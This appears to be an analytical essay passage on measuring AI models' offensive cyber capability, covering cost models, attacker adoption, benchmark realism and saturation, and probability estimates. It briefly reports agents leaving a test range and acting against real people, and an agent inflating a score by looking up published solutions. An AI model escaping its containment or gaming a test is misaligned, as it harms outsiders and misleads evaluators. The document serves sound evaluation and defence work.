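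These shares limit how much AI can save. If a stage makes up a share *s* of the cost and AI makes it *k* times cheaper, the attack costs 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of the original amount. Exploits and malware make up 36 per cent of the cost, so making them ten times cheaper would reduce the cost of an attack to 68 per cent of the original. Even if they were free, 64 per cent would remain, and the same budget would pay for only about 1.6 times as many attacks. To make attacks ten times cheaper, AI would have to help with almost every stage.

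DeepMind then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished CTF tasks aimed at the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. That score is outdated, since the model is several generations old and could run only 30 commands per task. The fast agent in Unit 42's study of real campaigns would run 30 commands in about five minutes.

Gemini solved 40 per cent of the tasks on avoiding detection but only 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues argued that testers were neglecting evasion. Since then, models have become very good at writing exploits, while agents in real attacks have left many traces, so evasion is no longer the stronger skill. Testing it still seems worthwhile.

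The method needs incident data that few organisations have, and its costs are experts' guesses that a single case can skew. Including the SolarWinds espionage campaign raises the average cost of an attack's final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The researchers also picked the thirteen cases for their exceptional impact, so the shares may not apply to a cheap break-in at Brindle. For the last step, they chart possible savings rather than measured costs.

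### What attackers adopt

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a model's ability is only one part of the risk. Their argument has four premises:

- Risk depends on what attackers could do with a model, how often they do it, and how much harm they cause each time.
- A benchmark measures whether the model can do a task, which only partly determines how often attackers will use it.
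- Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little skill or helps them avoid defences.
- The harm depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not attack before.

A model can therefore score highly on a test and still add little risk. The main example is phishing. Models could write convincing emails by 2023, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Another organisation's count dropped suddenly after a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that the difficulty of writing emails was not what limited phishing. These counts don't show whether each message fooled more people, so they are weak evidence that AI made no difference.

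Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for help with 100 small hacking tasks. The models agreed to at least 90 per cent of the requests, and their accuracy ranged from 33 to 55 per cent. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because a chatbot sped up known techniques but didn't enable complete beginners to carry out an attack. RAND's later trial of chatbots supported a similar conclusion.

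The events of 2026 support much of this argument. The Cairn campaign was cheap and attacked many targets at once, as the premise about adoption predicts. The researchers also warned that agents might spread once building a scaffold no longer took great skill, and the rapid spread of ARTEX after its code became widely available fits that warning. Their point about impact has held up too, since hundreds of supposed PHP2Shell exploits did not lead to mass break-ins and nobody has shown that the Cairn operator made money.

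Other parts of the argument have held up less well. Attackers adopted agents even though agents are noisy, so they evidently don't need a tool to help them avoid defences. GTG-1002's techniques were not new, but the speed and number of its attacks still mattered. The framework lists factors but doesn't weight them, so two people can apply it to the same tool and reach different conclusions.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. That is true, but the objection has become stronger in 2026. ARTEX spread within weeks, so a finding of low adoption can be out of date before anyone publishes it. Researchers should therefore keep measuring a capability even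 when low adoption gives them good reason to think it is doing little harm today.

Studying adoption is cheap compared with building a range, but it depends on data that AI companies and security firms mostly keep private, and on public records that leave out careful attackers.

### Making tests more realistic

Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from June 2026, has agents attack real phones, databases and online services. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal (such as reading the messages on a phone), and the agent's starting access, tools and budget. The agent can choose how to attack, but must retrieve a hidden string to prove it succeeded.

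When testers plant a flaw, they know roughly how hard it is to find. Irregular has to predict the difficulty instead, using factors such as how closely experts have already examined the code. It sorts its challenges into four bands, from easy to elite, and later compares its predictions with how far models got.

Irregular also records partial progress. For example, testers install an app with a unique name on a phone, where the browser should not be able to find out which other apps are installed. If a model with access only to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

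Failures are harder to interpret than successes. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges, which could mean that it was not good enough or that some of them could not be solved within the budget. Results also go out of date, because a flaw that nobody knew about in June may be public by September. Irregular therefore considers two models comparable only if they attempt the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

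The systems in FrontierCyber keep their built-in protections, but the benchmark does not yet penalise an agent for setting off alerts. Irregular mentions such a penalty as a possible extension. The right penalty is not obvious, because defenders respond at different speeds. In the military scenario that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, the defending agent saw 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes and had blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. At Hugging Face, several tools raised signals, but nobody connected them in time. Ending a run at the first alert would therefore understate how well agents would do against many companies. It would be more realistic to measure how long real security teams take to act on such alerts and end the run after that long.

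Results with and without a defender should also be compared over similar attack times. In the military scenario, the attacker took 16 hosts in about 48 hours over five sessions without a defender, and none in a defended run that lasted less than seven hours. Undefended sessions of about four and eleven hours had yielded three and eight hosts, so the defender may have saved between three and eight hosts in that time, rather than 16. The attacker also failed to get into this network when the weaker alias2-mini model defended it, although the model put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls. The researchers credit strong passwords and other existing protections for that result.

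More realistic tests can also be more dangerous, as AISI found when agents left its test range and acted against real people. The table lists what each method requires and what it misses.

| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's cost estimates | Incident data and experts' time | Attacks unlike the chosen cases |
| Adoption and impact | Data about attackers | Sudden changes in what attackers use |
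| Ranges with AI defenders | More agents and many repeated runs | How human security teams react |
| Penalties for alerts | Realistic monitoring | Alerts that staff would ignore |
| Decoy servers | Extra machines to build and maintain | Whether anyone acts when an agent touches one |
| Unseen real systems | Devices and expert review | Whether a failed challenge was solvable |
| Authorised trials | The owner's cooperation and close supervision | Surprise, and the need to make a profit |

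Authorised trials let the owner fix what the agents find, which the others mostly don't. In AISI's test on a copy of its cloud platform, every model found something worth patching. A company may learn more about its own security from such a trial than from any benchmark score.

### How quickly tests wear out

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. If two models solve 48 and 49 of 50 tasks, their scores differ by only one task, even though the stronger model might have solved much harder tasks if the test had included any. Epoch AI pointed out that early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had this problem.

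Several hacking tests have gone from very hard to nearly solved in a year or two, and some much faster:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10 per cent, early 2024 | 93 per cent, February 2026 |
| Irregular's hard private tasks | Near zero, mid-2025 | About 60 per cent, late 2025 |
| AISI's expert-level CTF tasks | None solved before April 2025 | 73 per cent, April 2026 |
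| Zero Energy | No success by GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |

AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, similarly told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells AI-run security testing, so he has a reason to advertise this, but the table makes his claim believable. Slater also thinks testers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

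A test can saturate without any improvement in skill if models find the answers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an agent on a commercial practice lab. In one run, it captured 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could confirm only 14 flags as its own work.

A saturated test still shows the minimum a model can do. The best models can clearly solve Cybench tasks, for example, and the benchmark remains useful for checking smaller models. But a perfect score doesn't show how much more a model could do, and a low score on a new test may soon rise.

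### Six questions about a new claim

Someone reading about a new test or attack can get a long way by asking the following:

1. What did the agent start with? Source code, a password or a foothold inside the network can remove the hardest part of an attack.
2. Who or what opposed it? Locked-down machines are one kind of obstacle, and a person who reads the alerts is another.
3. How many attempts did it make, and how much computing did each one use? One success in a single run means something very different from one success in a thousand.
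4. What did people do before, during and after the attack?
5. What counted as success? A crash, control of a server and a paid ransom are all "successful attacks" in somebody's count.
6. What would a skilled person with ordinary tools have achieved? If a free script would have worked just as well, the AI added little. Uplift trials answer this directly, but most claims come without one.

The next table applies these questions to GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy and to GTG-1002's espionage campaign.

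| Question | Zero Energy | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Safeguards off; a head start from a setup error | A purpose-built framework, a list of targets and a cover story |
| Opposition | Stronger security controls, but nobody watching | The ordinary defences of about 30 organisations |
| Attempts | 12 runs, all successful | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins |
| People's part | Preparing the test; no help during the runs | Choosing targets, approving steps, checking results |
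| Success | Solving the range | Intrusions that Anthropic confirmed |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed | Perhaps a ten-person team, by Anthropic's rough estimate |

The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that the model can repeatedly find its own way through a fairly secure network when nobody interferes. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much models have improved, but comparing the model with people would require human testers on the same range. The most useful next experiment would remove the head start and add a security team.

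The older Astra model's result shows why it matters which attempts are counted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. AISI's statement that the model succeeded in every *completed* run is fair, since the model did not cause the fault. But the same wording would be misleading if a tester left out runs because the agent had got stuck.

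GTG-1002 is evidence for a broader claim because its targets were real and did not know an attack was coming. But the evidence is weaker because the number of break-ins and how much the operators contributed are both uncertain. The campaign also used a 2025 model, so it is a poor guide to what agents can't do in December 2026.

### Multiplying the probabilities

An attack succeeds only if several things go right, and a test usually measures one of them. To combine them, one can multiply *conditional probabilities*, each of which is the chance of a step succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. Suppose somebody sets an agent on a medium-sized company. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates:

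- The agent gets into the network: 30 per cent.
- Once inside, it would reach valuable data if nobody interfered: 90 per cent.
- If so, nobody stops it before it has copied the data: 50 per cent.
- With the data in hand, the attacker makes money from it: 20 per cent.

The chance of a profitable attack is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent. Here is what happens when a single input changes:

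| Change | Chance of a profitable attack |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 per cent |
| Reaching the data: 10 per cent instead of 90 | 0.3 per cent |
| Reaching the data: 100 per cent instead of 90 | 3.0 per cent |
| Nobody stops it: 95 per cent instead of 50 | 5.1 per cent |
| Nobody stops it: 5 per cent instead of 50 | 0.3 per cent |
| Making money: 80 per cent instead of 20 | 10.8 per cent |

A cyber range without defenders mostly helps to estimate the chance that an agent reaches the data. Raising that chance from 10 to 90 per cent made a profitable attack nine times as likely, but going from 90 to 100 per cent makes it only about a ninth more likely. Once agents succeed 90 per cent of the time, better information about defenders and about how criminals make money would improve the estimate of real-world risk far more than another perfect range score.

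The number of attacks also matters. If attackers try this on 1,000 similar companies, they would profit from about 27. If they try it on 10,000, they would profit from about 270, even with no improvement in the model. Adoption, the subject of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument, enters the calculation through the number of attacks.

Using averages for all companies can easily give the wrong conditional probabilities. Suppose half of companies are careful and half are careless. An agent gets into 5 per cent of the careful ones and 55 per cent of the careless ones, which averages 30 per cent. Once it is inside, the chance that nobody stops it is 10 per cent at a careful company and 90 per cent at a careless one, which averages 50 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives a 15 per cent chance of getting in and not being stopped. The correct figure is 25 per cent, because most of the companies the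 agent gets into are careless. Splitting an attack into many steps and using an average for each can make almost any attack look unlikely.

### Two ways to misread a result

One error is to dismiss a result because the test was artificial. Every test leaves something out, and the omission matters if the missing part would have protected the target in question. AISI's ranges had no security team, which matters a great deal for a bank but much less for Brindle. Criticism of undefended ranges was reasonable in April 2026, but by July agents from another test had spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems despite the company's security team.

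The opposite error is to treat a score as a forecast of harm. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 do not mean a company has a 100 per cent chance of a break-in. They don't measure how many attackers will have such a model, whom they will attack or what they will do with the access. People who expected mass break-ins from PHP2Shell made a similar mistake by assuming a working exploit would work everywhere.

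Organisations can avoid both errors without a precise forecast. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. This advice is sensible even if the chance of an attack is very uncertain, because many precautions are cheap. If a break-in would cost Brindle $50,000, paying its contractor another $400 a year to install patches promptly is worthwhile as long as it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 0.8 percentage points.
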